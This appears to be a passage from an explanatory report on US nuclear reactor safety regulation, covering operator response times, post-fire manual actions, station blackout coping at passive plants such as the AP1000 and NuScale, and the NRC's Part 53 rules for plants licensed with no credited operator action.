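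The last step is monitoring human performance after the plant puts the change into use. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) describes NUREG-0711 as a sequence of twelve elements that runs from planning through design and testing to operation and ends with this monitoring. Later changes to crews, displays or procedures could invalidate the original simulator result.

These steps are more demanding than a formula, but they can allow an owner to justify a shorter time than the standard gives if the task is simple, the simulator is faithful and crews are consistently quick. The difficulty is greatest when the failure that requires operators to act manually also affects what they see in the control room.

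### People as a backup for software

Digital protection systems often run the same software in several redundant channels, so one programming error could disable every channel in a common-cause failure. NRC reviewers use the guidance in Branch Technical Position 7-19 to assess whether the plant could cope with such a failure during a design basis accident.

If software fails during an accident, a separate automatic system could take over, or operators could start the safety equipment themselves. The 2008 white paper proposed that the NRC accept manual action and offered a way to estimate the time operators would need. The method used realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones because an accident combined with a software failure is less likely than an accident alone.

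Under the white paper's proposal, operators would need almost no time for diagnosis if at least two separate alarms sounded. Two alarms would make a false alarm unlikely, and the crew would not have to identify the accident before opening their emergency procedures. If the software failure also affected the normal displays, a special alarm on independent equipment would direct the crew to procedures for restoring basic safety functions, and the crew would be trained to respond to it in only that way.

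The paper allowed one minute for diagnosis, the same as for a manipulation. It also counted the use of several controls as one manipulation if they were together on a screen or panel. Opening two valves and starting a pump would count as three manipulations under a strict reading of the US standard but could count as one on a touch screen.

For a rare accident, the 1994 formula gives 28 minutes for these three manipulations, including a fixed 5-minute allowance for action. The white paper's method could give as little as two minutes, one for diagnosis and one for the controls. Its explanation doesn't mention the fixed allowance, and the total would be seven minutes if the analyst kept it. Any extra steps in the procedures would add to these figures.

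The NRC staff thought that such quick diagnosis was unrealistic. An accident combined with a software failure could set off a cascade of alarms, and the crew might need time to understand that the protection system had failed. Computerised procedures might also be unavailable. The reviewers also pointed out that software can fail partially. A display that continues to show plausible but wrong values could mislead the crew for much longer than a blank one, which is obviously broken.

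The Oak Ridge simulator exercises give the industry's argument some support, since most teams responded to unmistakable alarms within seconds. But the 95th percentile response time for a stuck relief valve was nearly six minutes, even though those teams had working instruments. A crew can tell from two alarms that something is wrong, but not whether the rest of its information is reliable.

The white paper would have allowed an owner to obtain a licence using calculations and walk-throughs and leave the full simulator trials until afterwards. The staff also asked why the trials should wait and what would happen if crews failed them. By then the plant might be built, which would make adding an automatic system far more expensive.

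The proposed pass mark was weak as well. The crews' average time could not exceed the estimate, and each crew had to finish within the time available. Suppose the estimate is 7 minutes, the time available is 10, and four crews take 5, 6, 6 and 9.5 minutes. They pass because their average is about 6.6 minutes and the slowest crew has 30 seconds left. The paper allowed owners to test fewer crews if the results gave 95% confidence in the average, but even a reliable average is little help in predicting how long the slowest crew will take.

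The test in the NRC's later review plan uses the same two comparisons but adds the error-recovery margin to each crew's time. With a 3-minute margin, the slowest crew's total is 12.5 minutes, and the action fails the test. This is a better test for a backup because the crew would be acting after the main protection had already failed.

The white paper kept one restriction from the US standard: if a credited action was required within 30 minutes, operators had to be able to perform it from the main control room. Its method therefore didn't apply to field actions, which became the subject of a separate dispute over fires.

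### Manual actions after a fire

In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, according to *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), a submission by an anti-nuclear group. Operators kept the reactors cooled by switching to other equipment, running some of it by hand, and rigging temporary wiring.

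The episode showed how valuable manual actions can be, but the NRC's investigators recommended separating cables better rather than relying more on people. A 1980 rule for older plants gave owners three ways to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment when duplicate sets shared a fire area. They could install a three-hour fire barrier. They could also use a one-hour barrier, or more than 20 feet of space free of combustible material, if they added fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers.

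In the early 1990s the NRC learned that Thermo-Lag, a widely used fire barrier material, would not withstand fire for as long as required. Inspectors later found that some plant owners hadn't replaced it and were relying on workers to operate equipment by hand, often without NRC approval. NIRS said that the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had more than 100 unapproved manual actions.

The NRC proposed a rule in March 2005 that would have accepted manual actions if the fire area also had detectors and automatic suppression. Under the proposal, the owner had to show that workers could reach the equipment and bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant remains hot. The owner's timeline had to start when the fire was detected and account for smoke and damaged equipment. Workers needed written procedures, and those assigned to these actions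 couldn't also be fighting the fire.

An established crew would have to demonstrate the actions periodically. One success would show that the actions were feasible, but reliability required a time margin to cover conditions that a rehearsal couldn't reproduce and differences between crews. The NRC looked for data to calculate this margin but found nothing suitable. It then convened an expert panel, which recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time. An action that typically took 15 minutes would need at least 30 minutes available.

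Whether doubling the time is enough depends on how much response times vary between crews. If the demonstrated time is the median and response times have the spread found for the stuck relief valve at Oak Ridge, about one crew in five would take more than twice as long. For that to fall to one in twenty, the spread σ would have to be about 0.42, half the Oak Ridge value. Walking to a valve probably varies less than diagnosing a fault, so a factor of two may be adequate for simple field actions, but the panel had no measurements to confirm this.

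Doubling the demonstrated time also adds little margin for short actions. A task demonstrated in 4 minutes would gain only 4 minutes, which a delay at a locked door could easily use up. The NRC therefore asked for comments on a minimum addition of perhaps 10 minutes, and on whether some actions should have a factor as high as four.

Industry groups called the factor of two arbitrary and argued that their plant calculations were already conservative. The second point has some merit, because a pessimistic calculation can understate the time available. The NRC had itself suggested that owners might count such conservatism towards the margin, but they would need to show how many minutes it added.

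The industry also objected to the cost of automatic suppression. NIRS opposed the rule too, but argued that manual actions could not offer the same assurance as barriers that laboratories had tested in furnaces. The NRC had conceded part of this argument in its proposal, saying that human reliability did not approach that of a three-hour barrier used as the only protection.

The commission approved the rule's withdrawal in February 2006 (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2006). According to NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2006), the agency had wanted to reduce the number of owners asking for exemptions, but it withdrew the rule after industry comments indicated that many would still need them because they couldn't meet the suppression requirement or the other criteria.

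Owners with unapproved actions then had to bring their plants into compliance, adopt a risk-informed fire standard or request an exemption. The NRC gave them six months to begin corrective action before it ended its lenient enforcement policy, and generally no more than three years to finish.

The NRC kept the work on feasibility and reliability after the withdrawal and published a more developed version in October 2007 as its fire guide, NUREG-1852. The guide separates preventive actions, which workers take on entering the fire procedure without further diagnosis, from reactive actions, which they take when equipment begins to malfunction. Reactive actions need more time because someone must first notice the fault and work out what it means.

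One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, applies the guide to individual fire areas, with photographs of the equipment and sketches of the areas. It also estimates how quickly smoke detectors would respond. Detection time can matter as much as the workers' speed, because a fire that burns undetected for five minutes may damage the cables before anyone starts walking to a valve.

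## Passive plants that cope for 72 hours or longer

Help can take days to reach a nuclear plant after a storm or an earthquake, so designers also need to know the plant's coping time. This is how long the plant can survive a stated loss, such as the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power, on its own resources.

Unlike a grace period, coping time may depend on the operators' actions. Suppose a plant loses all AC power and cools its core with a steam-driven pump whose controls run on batteries. The batteries would normally last three hours, but the crew can make them last eight by switching off other equipment early. The plant then has a coping time of eight hours and a grace period of three.

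### The station blackout rule

A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own emergency generators, which leaves only the batteries. Since 1988 the NRC's station blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, has required each plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses grid power and how long it takes to restore. Under NRC guidance, these factors gave times of 2 to 16 hours, and most plants had to show that they could cope for 4 or 8 hours.

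An owner can instead install another source of AC power. *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132* (Crutchfield, 1995), a memorandum that combined two NRC policy papers, explains why the NRC staff preferred this for new plants with conventional pumps. An extra generator can power more equipment, bring the reactor to a cold state and run for as long as it has fuel, whereas a coping strategy works only for a limited time.

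Coping for four or eight hours is enough for most blackouts. *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions* (Waters, 2014), a set of draft nuclear industry answers forwarded to the NRC, gives the average time to restore grid power as about 2.5 hours and the longest US outage as five days.

### The 72-hour requirement

In the early 1990s, EPRI wrote requirements for a new kind of plant whose safety systems would have no pumps. According to Crutchfield, these passive systems had to work for 72 hours after the initiating event without operator action or offsite support. The requirement therefore sets a minimum for both the grace period and the coping time. The 72-hour figure seems to be a design convention, like the thirty minutes in the UK rule.

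Passive cooling can't make the reactor as cold as pumps can, because it passes heat to a pool of boiling water and the reactor must stay hotter than the pool. NRC guidance was for a pressurised water reactor to cool to 200°F (93°C) within 36 hours, while EPRI proposed 420°F (216°C) in the same time. The NRC accepted the higher temperature. Its staff reasoned that the colder state was mainly for inspections and repairs, and that a hotter reactor is also safe if the chain reaction has stopped, the fuel stays cool and the radioactive material stays contained.

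### A blackout at an AP1000

Westinghouse's AP1000 is a large passive reactor. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the only two operating in the United States in July 2026, according to *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification* (Dalton, 2026).

When AC power fails, the reactor trips and the main pumps stop. Decay heat boils away some of the water in the steam generators, and the falling level triggers passive cooling. Hot water from the reactor then flows through a heat exchanger, a bank of C-shaped tubes in a large tank inside the containment building. The inlet pipe is always open, and the outlet valves open on a signal from the protection system or if they lose air pressure. The heat exchanger sits higher than the reactor's main pipes, so hot water rises into it and cooler, denser water sinks back to the core.

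Westinghouse's *Changes to Passive Core Cooling System Condensate Return* (2014) describes the rest of the heat's path. After about four hours, the water in the tank boils. Steam escapes through vents in the tank's roof and condenses on the inside of the steel containment shell. Most of this water runs down the wall into a gutter and back to the tank. Water from a second tank, on the building's roof, runs down the outside of the shell under gravity and evaporates into a rising current of air.

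Batteries power the protection system and a set of depressurisation valves for at least 24 hours. If AC power has not returned after about 22 hours, a timer opens these valves while the batteries can still move them. Steam and water from the reactor escape into the containment building, the reactor pressure drops, and water from the tank inside the building flows into the core by gravity. This process, called open-loop cooling, is safe but can flood the containment building. Because flooding is so disruptive, Westinghouse's design limits significant flooding to once in 600 reactor-years.

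The crew can keep the depressurisation valves closed by checking that the plant is stable and then disconnecting the equipment that the 24-hour batteries supply. The reactor's water then stays in its own circuit, and the heat exchanger continues to cool it. According to Waters's draft answers, this closed-loop cooling doesn't last 72 hours automatically. An AP1000 can go 72 hours without operator action, but only by opening the valves on the first day.

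| Time without AC power | What happens | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The reactor trips and passive cooling begins | Nothing |
| About 4 hours | The inside tank boils | Nothing |
| About 22 hours | The depressurisation valves open | Nothing, unless the crew want to keep them closed |
| 72 hours | The roof tank's planned supply ends, as does the bottled air for the control room | Start small generators, refill the roof tank and ventilate the control room |
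| 7 days | On-site fuel and other supplies may run out | Bring more from outside |

The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, part of its AP1000 safety evaluation, lists the equipment that plant staff use at 72 hours. Small diesel generators power the monitoring instruments and a pump that moves water from a third tank to the roof tank and the spent fuel pool. Plant staff also open doors and run fans to cool the control room and the instrument rooms.

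### How much water three days takes

A rough calculation shows why the AP1000's limit is three days. Its core produces 3,400 megawatts at full power. The totals below come from interpolating between the decay heat shares in the first section, and they apply to water already at its boiling point.

| Period after the trip | Decay heat | Water it could boil off |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 640 MWh | 1,030 tonnes |
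| Second and third days | 780 MWh | 1,240 tonnes |
| Fourth to seventh days | 1,100 MWh | 1,750 tonnes |

The core could therefore boil off about 2,300 tonnes of water in three days. The roof tank holds nearly 2,900 tonnes, which leaves some allowance for water that runs off the shell without evaporating. Lasting a week would take another 1,750 tonnes at the top of a tall building. NRC's *Pre-Application Review of the AP1000 Standard Plant Design* warns that even the increase in building height and rooftop water from the smaller AP600 design might make the containment more vulnerable.

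Refilling the tank is much easier than enlarging it. After three days, decay heat evaporates about 22 tonnes of water an hour, roughly the flow of one fire hose. A small pump can replace that water, but someone has to start the pump.

The tank inside the containment building holds about 2,000 tonnes of water. Decay heat takes about four hours to bring that water from 30°C to its boiling point, which agrees with Westinghouse's figure. If no steam returned to the tank, it would boil dry in about three days, and the heat exchanger would lose much of its cooling power sooner. How long closed-loop cooling lasts therefore depends on how much of the steam returns.

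Suppose the heat exchanger works well until half the water has gone, and the staff keep the roof tank full.

| Share of steam that returns | Time until half the water has gone |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 days |
| 70% | 6 days |
| 80% | 11 days |
| 90% | 30 days |

The half-tank limit is hypothetical, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If the share of water that returns falls from 90% to 80%, the loss doubles and the cooling time drops by almost two-thirds. A small error in estimating how much water the gutters return could therefore cause a large error in the estimated cooling time.

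### ESBWR and NuScale

GE Hitachi's ESBWR, a boiling water reactor, avoids this dependence on returning steam. The NRC certified the design in 2014, but nobody has built it. In a blackout, the reactor's steam rises into isolation condensers, which are banks of tubes in pools above the containment. The steam condenses there, and the water flows back to the reactor by gravity while the pool water boils off into the atmosphere. The core produces 4,500 megawatts at full power, so by the same calculation the pools need to supply about 3,000 tonnes of water over 72 hours. After that, the staff have to refill them.

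NuScale's reactors are much smaller. In the version the NRC certified in 2023, each produces 160 megawatts of heat and sits in its own steel containment vessel, under water in a pool shared by up to twelve reactors. Steam can condense in heat exchangers in the pool. Alternatively, valves on the reactor vessel open when they lose power, and steam condenses on the inside of the containment vessel, which the pool cools.

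NuScale claims that this cooling can continue indefinitely, because the pool would take about a month to boil down and by then air alone could remove the remaining heat. The claim is plausible as far as the water supply is concerned, since twelve reactors would boil off about 6,000 tonnes in thirty days and the pool holds well over 10,000.

Boron dilution is another limit. Steam leaves dissolved boron behind, so long periods of boiling and condensing can produce water with too little boron in parts of the reactor vessel. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that this water could restart the chain reaction if it reached the core. NuScale changed the design to improve mixing, but the committee remained concerned about what might happen when operators tried to restore normal cooling. Operator error could therefore still be a risk in a plant that needs no action for a month.

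| Design | Where the heat goes | What limits cooling without operator action |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Through the steel containment shell to water and air outside | The roof tank, after 72 hours |
| ESBWR | Into pools that boil to the atmosphere | The pools, after 72 hours |
| NuScale | Into a shared pool, and later into the air | No time limit, according to the designer |

### The price of weak driving forces

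Passive systems can fail in ways that pumped systems don't. *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (SECY-94-084; Taylor, 1994), a policy paper for the NRC's commissioners, gives the example of a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. If the valve sticks shut, a pump can force it open, but gravity may not. A ten-metre column of water exerts about one atmosphere of pressure, whereas a high-pressure emergency pump can exert a hundred.

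The NRC normally assumed that check valves would work, because they need no power or signal. For passive plants, the staff proposed to treat them like powered valves, so a designer would have to show that the plant could survive the failure of any one of them. A valve would be exempt if the designer showed that it would fail no more than about once in 10,000 years. Crutchfield cites an IAEA paper which found that the failure rates of check valves are closer to those of active parts, such as powered valves, than to those of passive parts. The paper put the rate for active parts at 3 to 30 failures per million hours. Even the lower figure is about 260 times the staff's limit.

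EPRI argued that well-designed check valves would be extremely reliable and didn't need to be treated as active parts. The staff pointed out that EPRI had earlier endorsed an industry standard that did treat them that way. The staff's position was the safer one, because there was little experience of check valves working under such low pressure.

The NRC also decided to oversee some of the ordinary pumps and generators at passive plants. These non-safety systems don't have to meet the NRC's strictest rules for quality and testing, and the design basis analysis generally doesn't rely on them. But plants use them first in most disturbances, and they serve as a backup if passive cooling works less well than expected.

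To find out which of these systems matter, the designer recalculates the plant's risk assuming every standby non-safety system has failed. The calculated frequency of core damage must still be below once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that of a large release of radioactive material below once in a million. If the plant misses either target, the designer puts systems back into the calculation until the plant meets both, and the NRC oversees those systems. It also oversees others that the plant needs after 72 hours, after an earthquake, or to meet certain rules for events beyond the design basis.

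The AP1000 failed this test at first. With all the non-safety systems out of action, its calculated frequency of large releases was above the limit set by one of the NRC's risk goals. It passed only when Westinghouse included manual controls on a backup panel that let the crew trip the reactor and start the passive systems if the main protection system failed. The design basis analysis, by contrast, needs no operator action for 72 hours.

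The NRC put these manual controls under the plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits in its licence. It set less strict requirements for the other systems, such as the small generators. Owners have to test them and respond if they are out of service, but don't have to shut down the reactor if a repair takes too long.

Whether this is enough depends on how well the passive systems perform, and estimates of their performance were uncertain. The pre-application review records a staff estimate that the AP600's containment could have a 50% chance of failing after core damage, given reasonable variations in the assumptions. The NRC's goal was 10%. Later tests and analysis reduced the uncertainties but didn't remove them.

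Passive plants may also have more blackouts. EPRI asked for only one grid connection during operation, whereas existing plants need two, and for emergency generators with an overall reliability of 90%, which the staff considered lower than usual. Crutchfield treats this as a trade-off against the plants' longer coping time. That is reasonable if the passive systems work as designed, but a plant may have to rely on them more often.

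### Supplies after 72 hours

Westinghouse originally planned to bring in portable pumps, generators and air bottles after the first 72 hours, using commercial suppliers that the owner had identified in advance. The NRC staff refused to credit this equipment, for reasons Taylor (1996) explains in SECY-96-128, *Policy and Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600*.

The staff's main evidence was Hurricane Andrew, which hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992. The plant had no reliable grid power for six and a half days and ran on its diesel generators. All the roads were blocked at first, and fuel trucks couldn't get through for two days. The staff also objected that the owner wouldn't control the suppliers' equipment, that the surrounding towns would need it too, and that a release of radioactive material might prevent deliveries.

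The staff instead proposed requiring the site to handle every design basis accident with its own equipment for seven days, after which the owner could count on deliveries of supplies such as diesel fuel. The equipment didn't have to start automatically, but it had to be ready to connect and protected from natural disasters. The commissioners approved this in January 1997, which is why the AP1000 has its small generators and third water tank.

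This was a sound decision, since a disaster that cuts off the grid may well cut off the roads too. Under the NRC's plan, the plant's safety after 72 hours depends on its own staff until the eighth day, rather than on outsiders as Westinghouse had proposed.

### The condensate-return problem

Westinghouse stated in the certified AP1000 design that closed-loop cooling could continue "indefinitely". This depended on the share of steam that returned to the inside tank, which Westinghouse had assumed was constant. Its accident analysis covered only ten hours, but because the heat exchanger was still performing well at the end of that period, Westinghouse estimated that it could run for 40 days or more.

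The NRC published its rule certifying the amended design on 30 December 2011, according to *Staff Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (McCree, 2016). During detailed design work, Westinghouse rechecked its assumption about how much water returned and found that the share was lower than it had thought and changed over time. Some steam stayed in the air or condensed on cold walls and floors. Some water dripped from the dome, left the shell at welds and brackets, or splashed past the gutter.

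By January 2013 Westinghouse had confirmed that the design needed to change. It added pipes to carry water from two ledges on the shell straight to the tank, extended the main gutter and removed many of the brackets from the dome. With these changes, the calculated core temperature reached 420°F after 34.6 hours, 1.4 hours inside the limit.

The NRC staff also asked what "indefinitely" meant. In the draft answers, the industry proposed replacing it with 14 days, as a design goal with no safety credit. The safety requirement would be at least 72 hours, including the crew's action to keep the depressurisation valves closed. The 40-day estimate had fallen to "significantly longer than 14 days", but the ten-hour analysis was not strong evidence for either figure.

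The problem posed limited danger. In the affected accident analyses, the plant came closest to its safety limits within two and a half hours, well before the heat exchanger's tubes would begin to uncover. A reactor somewhat hotter than 420°F would still be safe, and open-loop cooling was available as a backup. Westinghouse found the mistake before any US AP1000 had started up.

The industry's argument that a failure would be very unlikely is weaker. The industry multiplied the chance of losing the grid (0.12 a year), the chance that both generators would fail (about 2%), the chance that the grid would still be down after a day, and the chance of unusually high decay heat to get about one in a million per year. But a storm or an earthquake could cause the first three together, so this figure may understate the risk.

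The case for 14 days has a similar weakness. The draft answers compare it with the longest US grid outage, given as five days, and with the 12 days Fukushima Daiichi took to regain grid power. But Turkey Point had already gone six and a half days without reliable power, and 14 days is only two days longer than the Fukushima outage.

The new pipes altered part of the certified design, so each owner needed an exemption. The *Levy Nuclear Plant Units 1 and 2 COL Application* lists the change as requiring prior NRC approval. NRC (2017) announced an exemption and licence amendment for more efficient condensate return in May 2017, more than four years after Westinghouse had confirmed that a change was needed.

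### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, an older version of the system in the ESBWR. Each had a tank of about 100 tonnes of water. The reactor produced 1,380 megawatts at full power, so two full tanks would have absorbed its decay heat for about ten hours.

The condensers started automatically about six minutes after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. They cooled the reactor faster than procedures allowed, so the operators stopped both and then turned one on and off to control the pressure. That condenser was off when the tsunami arrived, about fifty minutes after the earthquake.

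The flood disabled the generators and also the batteries, which a station blackout leaves working. The control room lost its lights and almost all its displays, so the operators could no longer see which valves were open. The condensers' control circuits were designed to close the valves if a pipe broke outside the containment, but they also signalled the valves to close when battery power was lost. Some of the valves may have stopped partway when their own power failed.

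Shortly after 6 p.m., some indicator lights came back and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened two of them and saw steam outside the building, which suggested that the condenser was working. When the steam stopped, they feared that the tank was empty and closed one of the valves again. Managers in the site's emergency centre still believed that the condenser was running. Later analyses suggest that the fuel was overheating by then. Inspectors afterwards found the tanks about two-thirds full or more, so the condensers had not run out of water.

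Unit 1 could probably have coped for hours longer if the valves had stayed open. Closing them on a loss of power was the safe choice for containing radioactive material, but it impaired core cooling. Designers who say that a valve fails to its safe position therefore need to say which safety function they mean.

The AP1000 avoids this conflict because its heat exchanger and tank are both inside the containment building, so no pipe between them passes through the wall. The ESBWR's condensers are outside the containment, so its designers still have to decide how the valves should behave when power fails.

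Bad information is harder to prevent through design. The operators at Unit 1 had never used the condensers in a real emergency, and they had to judge whether the system was working by looking at steam from a distance. An AP1000 crew would have working instruments and much more time. But to keep the depressurisation valves closed, they too would have to judge whether passive cooling was working and, if they believed it was, disconnect part of the protection system. According to the draft answers, the crew would do this only if the plant was clearly approaching a stable state, and would reconnect the equipment if conditions got worse.

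### The mitigation rule

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plant owners to prepare for longer blackouts. In 2019 it made the main orders permanent as 10 CFR 50.155, which covers events beyond the design basis. Owners must have strategies to keep the core and the spent fuel cool and the containment intact after an external disaster that cuts off all AC power and normal access to cooling water. They must be able to sustain these strategies until they no longer need them or have enough outside help.

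The rule doesn't set a number of hours. US owners generally plan to use installed equipment first, then portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and finally equipment from two national depots in Tennessee and Arizona. In 1996, the NRC staff refused to credit portable equipment from off site, but that decision was about design basis accidents. For rarer disasters, the NRC accepts such equipment if owners plan for its delivery and use.

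At an older plant, these strategies depend heavily on operators. Suppose the batteries last eight hours once the crew have disconnected unneeded equipment, and connecting a portable generator takes five hours. The crew then have three hours to spare, which flooded roads or damaged doors could easily use up. If the crew disconnect the equipment too late, the batteries may fail before the generator is ready.

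Staff at an AP1000 have much longer to act. When the NRC issued its 2012 order to Vogtle 3 and 4, it accepted that passive cooling would cover the first 72 hours and on-site equipment the next few days. The order therefore required strategies only for the final phase, when outside help arrives.

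## Plants licensed with no credited operator action

The staff of an AP1000 have three days before they must act. Designers of some newer reactors hope to remove that deadline, so that the safety analysis never relies on anyone acting. A regulator must then decide how many operators such a plant needs, what licences they should hold and whether they must be on site. The US NRC first faced part of this problem with one design, NuScale's, and in March 2026 it published rules for a class of plants.

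### NuScale's control room

The US staffing rule for conventional plants, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets crew size by the number of reactors and control rooms. Its table covers no more than two reactors per control room, and it also requires a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor. NuScale wanted to run twelve small reactors from one room, which would have required at least twelve operators at the controls.

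NuScale argued that crew size should depend on workload rather than the number of reactors. Its safety systems start automatically, its analysis of design basis accidents credits no operator action, and automation handles much of the routine work. The certified design had a crew of six licensed operators for twelve reactors. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan for three operators, without the separate technical adviser that US crews have had since the Three Mile Island accident.

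The evidence came from trials on a simulator of the shared control room. Crews worked through demanding scenarios, some with faults in several reactors at once. Observers checked whether the crews completed their tasks, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood each reactor's state.

Small trials can miss the slowest crews, but this matters less at NuScale than it did at Salem, where crews had only minutes to act. NuScale's risk assessment still included two important operator actions, both to add water after several systems had failed. The approval allowed a smaller crew but didn't establish that the plant could do without one, and the operators still needed individual licences.

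### The five criteria

The NRC's Part 53 is a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, which owners can use instead of the older ones. The final rule came out more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 creates a class called self-reliant-mitigation facilities, and the NRC decides whether a plant qualifies when it approves the operating licence. The plant must meet all five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). The examples in the right-hand column don't come from the rule.

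| Criterion | A plant it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The plant meets its safety limits without credited human action | One where the crew must switch the emergency pumps to recirculation by hand |
| The risk assessment meets its targets without human action | One that survives design basis accidents unaided but needs a manual trip in some rarer sequences |
| The design assigns no required safety function to a credited human action | One whose designers gave operators the job of isolating a leak |
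| Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't create a need for manual operation | One whose emergency pumps start automatically but can easily be switched off by mistake |
| Defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, needs no important human action | One whose only backup to passive cooling is a hose that staff must connect |

The risk assessment criterion is much stricter than a 72-hour grace period. The AP1000 has one, but it would fail the criterion if it still needed credit for its manual backup controls to meet its targets.

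Industry asked for a time limit in the defence-in-depth criterion. One commenter suggested seven days without intervention should be enough, and also proposed 72 hours. NRC (2026) refused in its replies to comments, calling such a limit arbitrary unless the plant had by then reached a defined end state without credited human action.

The NRC's test is better than a fixed time limit. Suppose two reactors each sit in a pool that takes ten days to boil dry. After that, air can cool the first reactor indefinitely, but the second overheats unless someone refills the pool. Both would pass a seven-day limit. Under the NRC's test, the first could qualify, but it would be hard to show that the second had reached a stable end state.

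The NRC doesn't apply the criterion to human actions after the end state, so the test still leaves room to argue about where the analysis may stop, rather than about the number of days. If the owner of the second reactor could end the analysis on day eight, when the fuel was cool and the pool still held some water, the refill wouldn't count.

Another commenter wanted "digital software/controls" listed among the acceptable protections against human error. NRC rejected this too, because the criterion is meant to ensure "highly robust mechanisms" such as inherent features or specially engineered protections. In another reply, however, it left applicants free to choose between automation, inherent characteristics and other methods. It seems that an applicant could rely on software that blocks a wrong command only by also showing that the software is robust, which the risk of common-cause failure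 makes difficult.

### Uncredited, useless and harmless

The five criteria establish that the safety analysis for these plants credits no human action. They don't establish that no human action would help, and they only partly establish that no human could make an accident worse. People sometimes treat these three claims as the same.

The NRC changed the defence-in-depth criterion because of the second claim. A commenter had complained that the proposed wording seemed to require every layer of protection to be independent of people, which would be excessive and probably impractical. The NRC agreed that this was unnecessary and said it didn't want to discourage operators from contributing. The final wording excludes only plants that need *important* human actions for adequate defence in depth. Operators who top up a cooling pool early are therefore doing something useful, even if the plant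 would have been safe without them.

The change makes the criterion more sensible but vaguer, since someone must now decide which actions are important. Slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, describe the wording as flexible.

The human-error criterion addresses the third claim, but it covers only credible errors that would make a safety feature unavailable. Two errors at Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency pumps and leaving the feedwater valves closed, each made a safety system ineffective. The criterion refers to human errors in general, so an applicant would presumably have to consider mistakes in maintenance as well as in the control room. But an analyst in 1978 might well have dismissed cutting back the pumps as not credible.

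People can also make an accident worse without switching anything off. One concern is that NuScale's operators might restart the chain reaction through boron dilution. It isn't clear that the criterion covers this kind of mistake, but an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

### Generally licensed operators

A plant licensed with no credited operator action still needs people to run it, and the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license anyone who operates a reactor's controls and to set uniform conditions for those licences. When a commenter suggested letting plant owners certify their own operators, the NRC replied that this would be contrary to the Act.

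Part 53 therefore creates the generally licensed reactor operator for these plants. The regulation automatically licenses anyone who holds the job and meets the rule's conditions, so nobody has to apply. At all other Part 53 plants, which the NRC calls interaction-dependent, operators need individual licences.

| | Individually licensed | Generally licensed |
|---|---|---|
| How the licence is issued | The operator applies to the NRC | The rule grants it to qualified job-holders |
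| Renewal | Every six years | None |
| Examinations | The NRC approves each one in advance | The NRC approves the programme |
| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval the owner proposes |
| Medical requirements | Yes | None in Part 53 |
| Simulator practice counts towards staying proficient | No | Yes |

Operators who work under a general licence still need substantial training. The owner must base the training on an analysis of the job, the NRC must approve the programme, and operators must pass an initial examination and then periodic ones. One commenter called the simulator requirements overly burdensome for people with no safety function and wanted these operators trained like other plant staff. The NRC refused because training programmes for other staff don't need its approval in advance.

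The owner reports the operators' names to the NRC once a year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence for violations. Rules on drugs, alcohol and general fitness for duty also apply.

The remaining duties are to monitor the plant, shut the reactor down, keep its equipment within the licensed limits, send staff to maintain or repair it, and carry out the emergency plan. All of these can matter in an accident, but the safety analysis doesn't depend on anyone doing them within a set time.

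The NRC considers immediate shutdown important enough that its final rule requires licensed operators at both self-reliant and interaction-dependent plants to be able to start one from wherever they are working. A commenter had noticed that the draft guaranteed operators an immediate means of shutdown only at self-reliant plants, even though interaction-dependent plants rely more on their operators.

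The rule doesn't say that this has to be at the plant. The NRC also confirmed that one operator's licence can cover comparable reactors at several sites if the same company holds all the reactor licences. It wouldn't let a licence cover a reactor design across different owners, because two owners of the same model may have different procedures, training and operating limits. This is reasonable, since an operator who knows the reactor but not the local procedures could still make a serious mistake.

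Another company wanted people without licences to select a reactor's operating "states" or "modes" and leave the details to the machine. The NRC said this might be allowed if those people didn't operate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect the chain reaction.

New York State objected to the new class of operator and wanted similar licences and medical standards for all operators. The NRC replied that these operators have minimal effect on safety. If so, strict medical rules are hard to justify, because there is no credited action that an operator's illness could prevent. The same finding also justifies the simpler licence and lighter oversight, so if the NRC wrongly classified a plant as self-reliant, several protections would be weaker at once. This makes the owner's duty to keep checking that the plant still meets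 the five criteria especially important.

Using generally licensed operators has a modest financial benefit. In its analysis of the proposed rule, the NRC estimated savings of about $2 million for a facility that used them, and one industry commenter saw no significant reduction in administrative work.

### The microreactor proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The details below come from the proposal and may change in the final rule, which a presidential order requires by 23 November 2026.

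NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) sets two entry criteria. The calculated dose to the most exposed member of the public in a severe accident must not exceed 1 rem, even if nobody shelters or evacuates. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

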